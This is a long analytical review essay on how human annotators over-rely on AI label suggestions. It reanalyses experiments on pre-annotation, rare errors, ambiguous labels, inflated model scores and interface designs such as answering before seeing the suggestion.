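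The online shop has a similar imbalance, since accepting a pre-annotation takes one click and replacing it means searching 300 labels. If this changed annotator A's odds of each kind of mistake as much as typing did in the experiment, then out of 1,000 messages she would accept about 45 wrong suggestions instead of 40 and wrongly change about 20 right ones instead of 27. Her total would hardly change (about 70 errors instead of 73), but more of the errors would be copied from the model, and those do more harm in training than scattered mistakes.

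Beck and colleagues propose having one group only judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. They didn't test this. The first group would presumably flag more correct suggestions as wrong, but the second group could catch those mistakes when it looked for a better value.

### First impressions and pay

Opening with three wrong suggestions had no clear effect on undercorrection, and the experiment was large enough that an effect of much more than 2 points would probably have shown up. The result also held when the researchers left out people who gave the same verdict on all ten tables.

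Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change, or may have judged each table separately. A third possibility is that many never noticed the early suggestions were wrong, because they got no feedback. The study therefore doesn't show that a bad start would be harmless in a project that gives feedback.

The bonus had no clear effect either. Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been doing their best, since they took longer than expected and some sent messages saying they enjoyed the work. Accuracy also varied a lot between tables, which they say wouldn't have happened if most people had been clicking blindly. They concede that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Only one person in ten could win it, so people who expected to finish in the middle of the field had no reason to try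 harder. It averaged 7.5 pence per person, or about 4% of the fee.

In the earlier analysis, people who had to type and could also earn a bonus flagged even fewer suggestions than the two separate effects would predict. But the regression tested four combinations of factors on four outcomes, and one or two of 16 such tests will often look significant by chance. Beck found the result difficult to interpret, and the later paper reports that including these combinations didn't meaningfully change its main findings.

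A bonus for overall accuracy also rewards annotators for accepting correct suggestions, which is easy. Paying for each error caught might work better, though it would also tempt people to flag too much. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered image, gives some support for paying per error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. However, how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

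### Attitudes to AI

A week before the main task, Beck and colleagues asked people six questions about AI and automation, answered on a seven-point scale. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken this survey. The researchers recruited the other 1,554 later because too few of the people surveyed came back for the main task.

Among those who had answered, the more sceptical half missed fewer errors but overcorrected more. They were more accurate overall because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

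It would be risky to hire sceptics on this basis. The study didn't randomise attitudes, so sceptics may also differ in education, patience or experience with spreadsheets, and any of these could explain why they caught more errors. Their advantage also depends on how many suggestions are wrong. If the gaps in the table carried over unchanged to the shop, where 90% of suggestions are right, sceptics would catch about 7 more errors per 1,000 messages but spoil about 23 more right labels. The figure of 23 is probably too high, since people at the shop would overcorrect less. If scepticism changed annotator A's odds of each mistake by the same factor as in the experiment, she would catch about 7 more errors and spoil only about 3 more right labels. We can't tell from the study which estimate is closer to the truth.

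Traits other than attitudes clearly mattered too. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits, but the coefficients in the dissertation don't support that ranking. Being in the more favourable half raised the log-odds of undercorrection by 0.32, whereas the gap between Black and Asian American participants was 0.74, and the gap between the fastest quarter of participants and each of the other quarters was around 0.6. The study doesn't explain the gap between ethnic groups. The later paper sorts attitudes into four groups instead of two, so its comparisons may differ.

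The participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half. Beck and colleagues regard them as typical of the annotators a project would normally recruit. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that people who return for a second task a week later are more conscientious than average.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* also found a link between trust and acceptance. Participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice were more likely to trust AI in health care (a correlation of 0.35). This is again only a correlation, and following the advice may have influenced what participants said about AI.

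Experimenters can randomise what people believe about a suggestion's source more easily than they can randomise attitudes. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them it came from either an AI or a person. When the score was too harsh, the gap between the revised mark and a fair one was 22% larger if the score was attributed to AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too lenient, the attribution made no significant difference. So a suggestion's stated source can affect how far people correct it, but if the cause were a general faith in AI, lenient scores should have been affected too.

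### Errors people overlook and errors they don't recognise

The kind of error made a far bigger difference than effort, pay or attitudes.

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A mistyped number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A value from the wrong cell of the table (another year or scope) | About 77% |
| A value that broke the project's definition rules | 31% |

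The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. For instance, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount instead of a percentage. A suggestion could break a rule and still match the table perfectly, so checking it against the table would seem to confirm it. People had only two options, so guessing would have caught half of these errors. They caught 31%, which means that most people believed the suggestion was right and weren't just guessing.

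A participant can catch a mistyped number just by comparing it with the table, so most of the 18% who missed it probably didn't look closely. Only 31% of participants recognised the problem with the rule-breaking value. If about 20% didn't look closely at that value either, the 69% who missed it would also include roughly 49% who looked closely but didn't know it was wrong. This estimate is rough because people may pay more attention to some tables than to others.

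It is also hard to separate not looking from not knowing. A participant who studied the table but didn't read the rules below it lacked knowledge that was on her screen. A table from the phone maker BlackBerry is a clearer case of not knowing. Its suggestion was right, but only 21% accepted it. Confirming it required knowing that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways.

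Looking longer seems to help only up to a point. The fastest quarter of participants missed about 13 percentage points more of the errors than the rest, but the other three quarters hardly differed from one another. Past a certain minimum, more time didn't give participants the knowledge they lacked. A bonus or a reminder to concentrate wouldn't either, which may be another reason why pay had no effect.

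These catch rates are based on only four wrong suggestions, so each kind of error probably appeared in just one or two tables. The 31% may be due as much to one confusing table as to rule-based errors in general. The BlackBerry table was probably one of the three correct suggestions that were scored. If so, it accounted for about four fifths of all overcorrections, and people wrongly flagged the other two only about one time in ten. The findings on overcorrection, including the effect of typing, may therefore also depend heavily on one difficult table.

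Whether more reviewers would help also depends on why people miss an error. If three people independently check a mistyped number and each has an 82% chance of catching it, a majority catches it 91% of the time. If each has only a 31% chance of catching an error, a majority catches it 23% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. More votes help when most people know the answer and a few slip up. When most people don't know the answer, the project needs clearer rules or someone who already knows them.

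Reviewers are also less likely to object to small errors than to large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's scores for teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the scores. The experts disagreed with 29% of the scores that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. Small errors in ratings may survive because a reviewer can reasonably see them as differences of opinion.

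To find out whether an annotator overlooked an error or didn't know the rule, a manager can return the missed items and tell her that each contains an error. If the annotator quickly finds the wrong digit, she hadn't looked properly the first time. If she still can't see why it's wrong to refuse to take back a kettle that arrived broken, she needs to learn the 60-day rule.

### When few suggestions are wrong

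More than half of the scored suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and few projects would use a model with that error rate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an automated aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than no aid. The ten tables also took only about nine minutes on average, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a longer task might have shown effects of fatigue. An annotator at the shop might read for hours and see one wrong label in ten, or one in a hundred if the model is very good.

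Annotators have a rational reason to flag fewer suggestions when errors are rare. Suppose that 80% of wrong suggestions look odd at first glance, and so do 10% of right ones. If half of all suggestions are wrong, an odd-looking one is wrong 89% of the time. If 10% are wrong, this drops to 47%, and if 1% are wrong, to about 7%. So when errors are rare, an annotator who decides on a first impression should let most odd-looking suggestions pass, and she will miss many of the few errors there are. She can avoid this only by checking further, for example by opening the returns policy. If 1% of suggestions are wrong, she would have to check about 13 odd-looking ones to find one error, and she may well stop after a dozen checks that find nothing.

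Psychologists have studied the same problem in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

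Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, showed that it also affects labelling. They re-analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority answer of seven students made misses slightly more common, because votes fail on errors that most people don't recognise.

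Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for medical labelling. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed blast cells. Participants also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and got immediate feedback on them. When a fifth of these feedback images showed blast cells too, people missed around 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images. When half did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The unlabelled images had the same mix in both conditions, so people's expectations must have come from the feedback. The lack of feedback may therefore explain why Beck and colleagues' opening suggestions had so little effect.

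Feedback on many seeded errors could also make annotators warier of suggestions. Since few suggestions at the shop are wrong, annotators could end up changing enough correct ones to cancel the benefit.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect to systematic biases in how people weigh evidence and respond to it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. These explanations suggest different remedies. Breaks might help someone whose mind has wandered, but they wouldn't change how much evidence an attentive annotator wants before she flags a label.

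None of these people were reviewing an AI's suggestions, and wrong labels are very different from cancerous cells. The closest comparison is with people who monitor automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. This supports the worry that better models get less scrutiny. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on more reliable automation, but still less than its reliability justified. As a model improves, annotators might therefore miss a larger share of its errors while still rejecting too many of its correct suggestions.

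Annotators can notice errors even when they are rare. In Levy's study of hospital notes, 15% of the pre-annotated labels were wrong, and the median clinician missed 17% of those. Beck and colleagues' crowd workers missed about a third, although they saw far more errors. The clinicians' medical training and practice with feedback probably mattered more than how often the model was wrong.

Comparing such different studies can't isolate the effect of rarity. A researcher could do so by mixing the same 20 wrong labels with 20 right ones for some annotators and 380 right ones for others, then comparing which kinds of error each group missed. If the second group caught fewer mistyped numbers, that would suggest they had stopped looking. The groups might differ little on rule-based errors, since most annotators would miss those however often they appeared.

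## What happens when there is no single right label?

To count how often annotators accept wrong suggestions, researchers need to know which suggestions are wrong. In many labelling tasks nobody knows, because careful people who understand the instructions still disagree about the right label.

Suppose the online shop wants to know which messages are complaints, and a customer writes, "This kettle works, which is more than I can say for the last one." Of 100 annotators working alone, 60 call it a complaint and 40 don't. Another 100 annotators see the suggested label "complaint", and 90 accept it. Some of them would have answered differently on their own, but none has clearly over-relied on the suggestion, because "complaint" is a reasonable label for this message. However, the labels now make the message look like an easy case, which is a problem if the shop wants a model that recognises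 borderline messages and passes them to a person.

Whether the loss matters depends on why people disagreed. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, attributes some of the variation to texts that allow several plausible answers. It also recommends that guidelines state whether annotators should mark explicit judgements, implied ones or both, since people who have to guess will guess differently. Some people also misread the text. A suggestion that raises agreement may have hidden a real difference of opinion, filled a gap in the guidelines or corrected a mistake, and the agreement score doesn't show which.

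An annotator still over-relies on AI when they use a suggestion that no informed reader would defend, such as "late delivery" for the message above. For suggestions within the reasonable range, researchers can only compare aided annotators with unaided ones. In the example, the rise from 60 to 90 means the suggestion changed the answers of at least 30 people in 100. The comparison can't show whether their new answers were better, or whether they read less carefully or noticed something they would otherwise have missed. Totals for a whole dataset show even less, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

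### Themes in conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using 400 short excerpts from recorded conversations. Half came from small groups that met in New York in 2022 to discuss their vaccine decisions and the help they had found during the pandemic. The other half came from 2021 conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities.

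Each set had a codebook, a list of labels with definitions. Community workers had helped to write the New York codebook, which had 20 labels. The Boston codebook had 41. An excerpt could have several labels or none. The label "Basing decisions on data" applies to speakers who mention considering data, research or evidence when choosing whether to get vaccinated, but it is unclear whether someone who says she "read up on it" qualifies. When crowd workers labelled the same excerpts in a trial run, their agreement was only low to medium, depending on the label.

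In the main experiment, the New York excerpts went to five groups of crowd workers:

- One group saw no suggestions.
- One saw a list of GPT-4's labels below the excerpt.
- One saw the same list with a note that it came from AI.
- One saw GPT-4's labels highlighted among the options on the form.
- One saw a list of labels from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

The Boston excerpts went to two groups, one without suggestions and one with GPT-4's plain list. In all seven groups, five people labelled each excerpt, and each person had 20 to label. That design requires 350 people, the number Schroeder and colleagues give in the published abstract. The preprint gives 410. The extra 60 may be people who did only part of their task, since the researchers reassigned some of the work.

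The main measure is overlap, the share of the model's labels that enough of the five people also chose. The table shows overlap for the New York excerpts.

| | At least 3 of 5 people | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 | Average time per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (overlap with GPT-4) | 40% | 24% | 8% | 54 seconds |
| GPT-4's suggestions, three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% | 66–79 seconds |
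| Llama's suggestions (overlap with Llama) | 65% | 53% | 30% | 91 seconds |

When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose more than four fifths of its labels, about twice as many as without them. Highlighting the labels on the form increased unanimity the most. All five people chose 38% of GPT-4's labels in that format, compared with 8% when nobody saw the suggestions. These percentages don't cover labels that people added themselves.

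Taking a majority vote makes the effect on individuals look larger than it was. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions the average person took, but the overlap figures give a range. The average person chose between 65% and 78% of GPT-4's labels with its suggestions, and between 30% and 54% without them. (The average is the sum of the overlaps for at least one, two, three, four and five people, divided by five. The overlaps for at least one and at least two people are unpublished, but they must lie between the three-person figure and 100%.) A vote can magnify a moderate change. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of choosing a label, a majority chooses it 41% of the time. If the chance rises to 75%, a majority chooses it 90% of the time.

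On average, people who saw suggestions took longer, but they also had to answer an extra question on each excerpt about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. A quick question could easily account for the 12 extra seconds with highlighted labels, though probably not for the 37 extra seconds with Llama's list. For a fair comparison, the control group should also have answered an extra question of similar length.

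In New York, people with suggestions gave higher ratings to their understanding of the task, their confidence in their answers, their understanding of the community and their ability to explain the community's concerns. In Boston, three of these four ratings were higher. On average, people rated the suggestions 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful and accurate overall).

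Schroeder and colleagues gave each person two test questions to check whether people still understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and didn't differ significantly between groups, which is some evidence that people hadn't stopped reading altogether. But the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone in the trial run agreed on the answers. The results therefore don't show how people handled ambiguous excerpts, where a suggestion could influence them most.

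### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

Many projects use their finished labels to test models, and Schroeder and colleagues show what happens when the model being tested also made the suggestions. They used the F1 score, which combines two measures. For a given label, with the people's majority answers treated as correct:

Precision = excerpts labelled by both model and people ÷ excerpts labelled by the model

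Recall = excerpts labelled by both model and people ÷ excerpts labelled by people

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only when precision and recall are both high. The label "basing decisions on data" shows how suggestions affect it. Unaided people gave this label to 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, while people with GPT-4's plain list gave it to 19. The paper also reports F1 scores of .36 and .81 for the two groups. Only one set of whole numbers fits all four figures:

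| "Basing decisions on data" | Unaided people | People with GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts labelled by people | 4 | 19 |
| Excerpts labelled by GPT-4 | 18 | 18 |
| Excerpts labelled by both | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 22% | 83% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% |
| **F1** | **.36** | **.81** |

(A table in the paper's appendix gives 12 as the number of excerpts GPT-4 labelled, but neither F1 score is possible with that number.)

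GPT-4's 18 labels are the same in both columns. Fourteen count as false alarms when scored against the unaided answers, but only 3 do when scored against the aided answers, because people had accepted the other 15.

Averaged over all 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 score rose from .47 to .79. Llama's rose from .44 to .79 when the researchers scored it against labels made with its own help. The score partly measures how often people accepted the model's suggestions, so it would have risen even if every accepted suggestion had been wrong. A project manager who saw only the .79 might decide too soon that the model was ready to label the rest of the data alone.

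A test set made this way would also be unfair to other models. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct and scored Llama against them, Llama's average F1 was .62. (The F1 scores printed for individual labels average .44, but recalculating them from the printed precision and recall gives .62.) Labels from people who had accepted most of GPT-4's suggestions would presumably count against Llama where it differed from GPT-4, including where unaided people would have agreed with Llama.

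The change from 4 to 19 also matters to anyone studying the conversations. The New York codebook has three labels for personal reasons behind a vaccine decision. People working without aid used "basing decisions on data" least often of the three. With GPT-4's list, it tied for second with "getting back to normal". A health department planning its next campaign could conclude from the aided labels that residents care a lot about data, but from the unaided labels that hardly anyone mentions it.

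### Did people give in to the model or learn from it?

The aided labels might be better. Unaided workers had to consider 20 options for every excerpt, and nobody told them when they missed a label. Levy's study of hospital notes showed that people leave out many labels even without a model's influence. If several speakers did mention research in passing, the unaided majority may have overlooked most of those mentions and GPT-4 may have pointed them out. GPT-4's 18 excerpts included all four that the unaided majority gave the label, which at least fits this explanation.

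People may also have learned something from the suggestions. The aided group gave "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts for which GPT-4 hadn't suggested it and the unaided majority hadn't chosen it. This is what one would expect if suggestions on other excerpts had taught people to apply the label more broadly, but four excerpts are too few to rule out chance, since different people labelled them in each group. The broader use may not be correct, because people could have learned either the codebook or GPT-4's mistakes in applying it.

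Some suggestions were doubtful. In one excerpt, shown in a screenshot in the paper, a speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and for helping people get jobs. GPT-4 suggested the label "employers", which the codebook reserves for speakers whose workplace influenced a health decision. The excerpt doesn't mention a health decision. It would be useful to know how many people accepted this label, because accepting it would be hard to explain as better use of the codebook.

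However, people didn't accept every suggestion. GPT-4's F1 score for "health education and support" rose from .20 to .76, but its score for "unmet community needs" rose only from .45 to .55. People who saw suggestions still often disagreed with the model on the second label. This suggests that they used some judgement, but it doesn't show that they used it on the right labels.

Having a second unaided group label the same excerpts would show how closely two such groups match, which nobody knows. If their F1 score against each other were only .55, GPT-4's original .47 would be close to the best any model could do against such noisy labels, and the rise to .79 might partly reflect people becoming more consistent. A score of .80 would instead mean that GPT-4 used the labels quite differently from people and that its suggestions pulled them away from a reading they shared.

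Researchers could also score each model against the labels people made with the other model's help. If the suggestions mainly helped people find labels they had overlooked, GPT-4 should score nearly as high against the Llama-assisted labels as against the GPT-4-assisted ones. If people mostly followed whichever model they saw, GPT-4's score should fall well below .79, perhaps to around .62, the level of agreement between the two models. Schroeder and colleagues released their labels, so this wouldn't require a new experiment.

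Even after a good result on that test, GPT-4 and Llama may share a misreading, because they agreed more with each other than either did with unaided people. Settling this requires a judgement that no model has influenced. The community workers who helped write the New York codebook also used it to label quotes from the conversations. If their labels cover the same excerpts, the most direct test would be to compare both groups' answers with them. The workers know what they meant by "basing decisions on data", so the model helped if they would have given that label to about 19 excerpts, and misled people if they would have given it to four.

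A further experiment could randomise the suggestion, showing half the annotators one defensible label for an ambiguous excerpt and the other half a different one. If each half mostly chose the label it saw, the suggestion determined the answer, regardless of which reading was right.

### Experts and their own topics

The crowd workers had no stake in the conversations and first saw the codebook during the experiment, so experts might be harder to influence. Choi, Akter and colleagues tested this in *The LLM Effect* (2024) with four specialists in international policy, who analysed long interviews about AI policy in India.

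The experts first decided which topics the interviews covered. Two saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and two worked without it. The pair without suggestions found 14 and 21 topics individually and merged them into a list of 27. The pair with suggestions found 14 and 12 and ended up with 12. They spent most of their effort grouping or removing GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were not on GPT-4's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of the five came up in only a small part of the interviews, but the experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have proposed such topics, and checking individual labels later would not have revealed the gap.

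Two people per group is far too few to measure this effect. Each expert also seems to have read a different interview, so the pair without suggestions may have had more varied material.

In the next stage, which had a better design, the experts assigned the 20 final topics to paragraphs of four new interviews, which averaged 44 paragraphs each. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without, and half of them started with the suggestions. Each interview was labelled by one aided and one unaided expert. The table shows how closely the experts agreed with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa.

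| Interview | Expert without suggestions | Expert with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .37 | .84 |
| 6 | .50 | .62 |
| 7 | .29 | .71 |
| 8 | .60 | .69 |
| **Average** | **.44** | **.72** |

GPT-4's average precision and recall were 44% and 58% when measured against the unaided experts, and 71% and 80% when measured against the aided experts. Combining the averages gives an F1 of about .50 without suggestions and .75 with them, close to the .47 and .79 for crowd workers. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to have made these experts much less open to influence from the suggestions.

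Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. Their design supports the claim that suggestions changed the labels, but like the study of vaccine conversations, it can't distinguish anchoring from help. Their statistical test also overstates the certainty. It gives a p-value of about 0.00000000000001 because it treats each of 176 paragraphs as independent evidence, although the labels came from only four people and four interviews. Treating each interview as one unit gives a p-value of about 0.07. The effect is probably real, since all four comparisons found a difference in the same direction, but its size is very uncertain.

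The time savings are uncertain too. The paper reports that experts worked through 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, an increase of 133%. These figures exclude one expert because of interruptions. That expert's recorded speeds were about 208 words a minute with suggestions and 251 without, and including them would cut the increase to about 64%.

The experts spoke their thoughts aloud while they worked. Those with suggestions found GPT-4's topics too general at first, but they grew more comfortable with them and felt that many matched their own thinking. They may have come to trust good suggestions, or their own thinking may have shifted toward the suggestions, which they probably wouldn't have noticed. After the study, all four still wanted to use a model's recommendations in their work, although some still worried about bias and over-reliance.

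### The same people before and after suggestions

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label with and without suggestions, so that differences between the two rounds would not come from using different people. The annotators labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's pre-annotations in the second.

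Agreement was much higher in the second round. The annotators also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation makes people's answers converge, which reduces the subjectivity the dataset was supposed to capture.

The order of the rounds weakens this conclusion. By the second round, the annotators had worked through a whole dataset, so they may have settled on a common reading of the guidelines or become less likely to overlook a label. Either could raise agreement without any influence from the model. Practice could also change how often they used each label. For example, someone who has seen many comments about landlords might more readily recognise an indirect complaint about rent.

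The researchers checked the model's labels and found no similar shift. This makes it less likely that the comments in the second round were simply about different things, because the model's labels should then have changed too. But the check can't rule out an effect of practice on the annotators, because the model didn't gain practice between rounds. Giving half of the annotators the pre-annotations first would have helped, though they might then have carried the model's labelling patterns into the unaided round. A separate group that labelled both rounds without pre-annotations would show how much agreement rises with practice.

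### Dividing up a video

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result with surveillance videos. Eighteen volunteers had to divide each video into segments, name what was happening and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. People can reasonably disagree about when an argument turns into a fight, or whether two related actions belong in one segment.

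Each volunteer labelled ten videos, five without suggestions and five with segments suggested by a model based on CLIP, which matches images with text. Six people labelled each video, three with suggestions and three without, and the researchers varied the order.

With suggestions, the mean time per video fell 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72% of the volunteers were faster. Agreement between annotators rose slightly, from .62 to .67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means identical divisions of the video. Annotations matched a six-person consensus about equally well with suggestions (.64) and without them (.63).

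Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, interpret the equal match as evidence that the suggestions don't distort people's judgement. The 2026 paper more cautiously acknowledges that a similar match doesn't rule out anchoring. This caution is justified, because three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the suggestions. Suppose that two of the three unaided people call a scene normal and one calls it abnormal, while a suggestion leads all three aided people to call it abnormal. The consensus is then "abnormal" by four votes to two, which matches everyone in the aided group but only one unaided person. The suggestion would appear to have improved people's judgement, when it had overturned the unaided majority.

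A fairer test would compare aided people with a consensus of unaided people only. It would also compare each unaided person with a consensus of the other unaided people, so that no one gets credit for agreeing with their own labels. With three unaided people per video, only two would be left to form that consensus, so the study would need more annotators.

Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that, with suggestions, the spread in people's start times for an event was 27% smaller and the spread in end times was 42% smaller. But people differed more in how many segments they used. The suggestions seem to have mostly helped people place boundaries consistently, which is often harmless, since a one-second difference in when a fight starts or ends matters to few projects.

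The evidence that people still disagreed about what the events meant is weaker than it looks. The paper measures the variety of labels with entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of a video's short time slices, pooled over all annotators in one condition, that have label c. Entropy hardly changed, falling from .64 to .60 for the normal or abnormal label and from 1.18 to 1.17 for the names of events. This doesn't show that differences of opinion survived, because entropy calculated this way can be high even when nobody disagrees. If everyone calls the first half of a video normal and the second half abnormal, each label covers half of the slices, and entropy is as high as it can be with two labels. To show that differences survived, the researchers would have to calculate entropy separately for each moment of the video and then average the results.

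The editing records are better evidence against blind acceptance. Annotators kept only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved a boundary in 65%, changed a label in 50%, and split or merged segments in 57%. In 32% they reversed the normal or abnormal label. Nobody deleted a suggestion, but this may mean little, because the suggestions were read-only and annotators had to copy them into their own workspace before using them. Someone who disliked a suggestion could presumably leave it where it was.

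People who edit a suggestion can still keep the structure the model proposed, as the physicians did when they corrected outlines on scans but stopped too soon. The videos show some sign of this. The researchers used an image model from the same family as the one behind the suggestions to measure how neatly people's segments grouped similar-looking frames. The score was higher with suggestions for 25 of the 30 videos, as one would expect if people had adopted some of the model's way of dividing them.

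### Why the studies may differ

The contrast comes partly from what the studies measured. The studies of vaccine conversations and policy interviews measured how much closer people came to the model's answers. The video study measured how closely people matched a consensus that the suggestions had helped to shape. A strong influence from the model could show up clearly on the first measure and hardly at all on the second.

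The tasks were different too. Visible changes in a video can prompt an annotator to move a suggested boundary, and the guide defined abnormal events as criminal, accidental or catastrophic. An annotator reading a remark about vaccines has to decide how much evidence is enough for "basing decisions on data". If the definition allows the model's answer, she has little reason to reject it, even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself.

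The video interface also required more effort and attention. Volunteers had instructions to watch each video in full before dividing it up, and they then had to copy any suggestion they wanted to use. The crowd workers could see the suggested labels as soon as they began reading an excerpt. The video volunteers had also completed a training session. The video suggestions may have been easier to doubt, since people changed the label on half of them. No study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

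The time annotators save is a poor measure of how much AI suggestions influence their labels. The crowd workers took longer with suggestions, yet their labels shifted a long way towards the model's. The video volunteers saved 23% of their time but edited most of the suggestions they used.

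## Does it help to change when and how the suggestion appears?

In the studies of videos and vaccine conversations, suggestions appeared at different times and in different ways. A project manager can choose when and how suggestions appear without changing the model.

| Design | Intended effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The annotator forms a judgement before the suggestion can influence it | Extra time on every item, including those the model gets right |
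| Wait for the suggestion | The annotator starts thinking during the delay | Idle time |
| Ask for the suggestion | The annotator reads the item and gets help only when she wants it | She may not ask when she needs to |
| Choose from a short list | The annotator compares a few likely labels | A slow search when the right label isn't listed |
| Start from a pre-annotation | The annotator saves clicks and typing | A label can enter the dataset without anyone having chosen it |

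### Answering first, waiting and asking

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared the first three designs in an experiment. People saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient to replace and a replacement, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

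Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation and, in one version, a confidence figure. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Another group had no AI. The analysis covers 199 crowd workers, each of whom tried two designs. The table shows how they did on the first choice, combining the three designs that made people answer first, wait or click.

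| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people who used them found the right ingredient only about half as often as people with no AI. On the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting for the suggestion or asking for it.

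The forcing designs also failed to raise accuracy over all meals, and the table suggests why. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, accuracy on the other three quarters must have been about

(56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72% with the suggestion at once

(57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67% with a forcing design

People's accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points when it was right. If the same changes applied at the online shop, where 90% of suggestions are right, a forcing design would prevent 19 errors per 1,000 messages and add about 45. It would reduce total errors only where more than about one suggestion in five is wrong. The 5-point loss is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but even a loss of just over 2 points would offset the 19 prevented errors.

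This suggests requiring a first answer selectively, as Buçinca and colleagues also propose. Suppose the model labels 200 of the 1,000 messages "unwanted purchase" and is wrong on 60 of them. Requiring a first answer only for those 200 would prevent about 11 errors and add about 7. The meal experiment did not test this selective approach.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. That claim relies on a correlation between individuals, in which those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it least, but people who notice that an AI is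 wrong have good reason to trust it less whichever design they are using.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the higher-scoring half and from 50% to 37% in the lower-scoring half, where the drop could have been chance. They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think hard. But the share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong clearly rose in both halves, by 21 points in the higher-scoring half and 17 in the lower. The gap was wider for the complete decision (9 points against 3). The paper doesn't directly test whether the two halves gained different amounts, so its evidence of unequal benefit is fairly weak.

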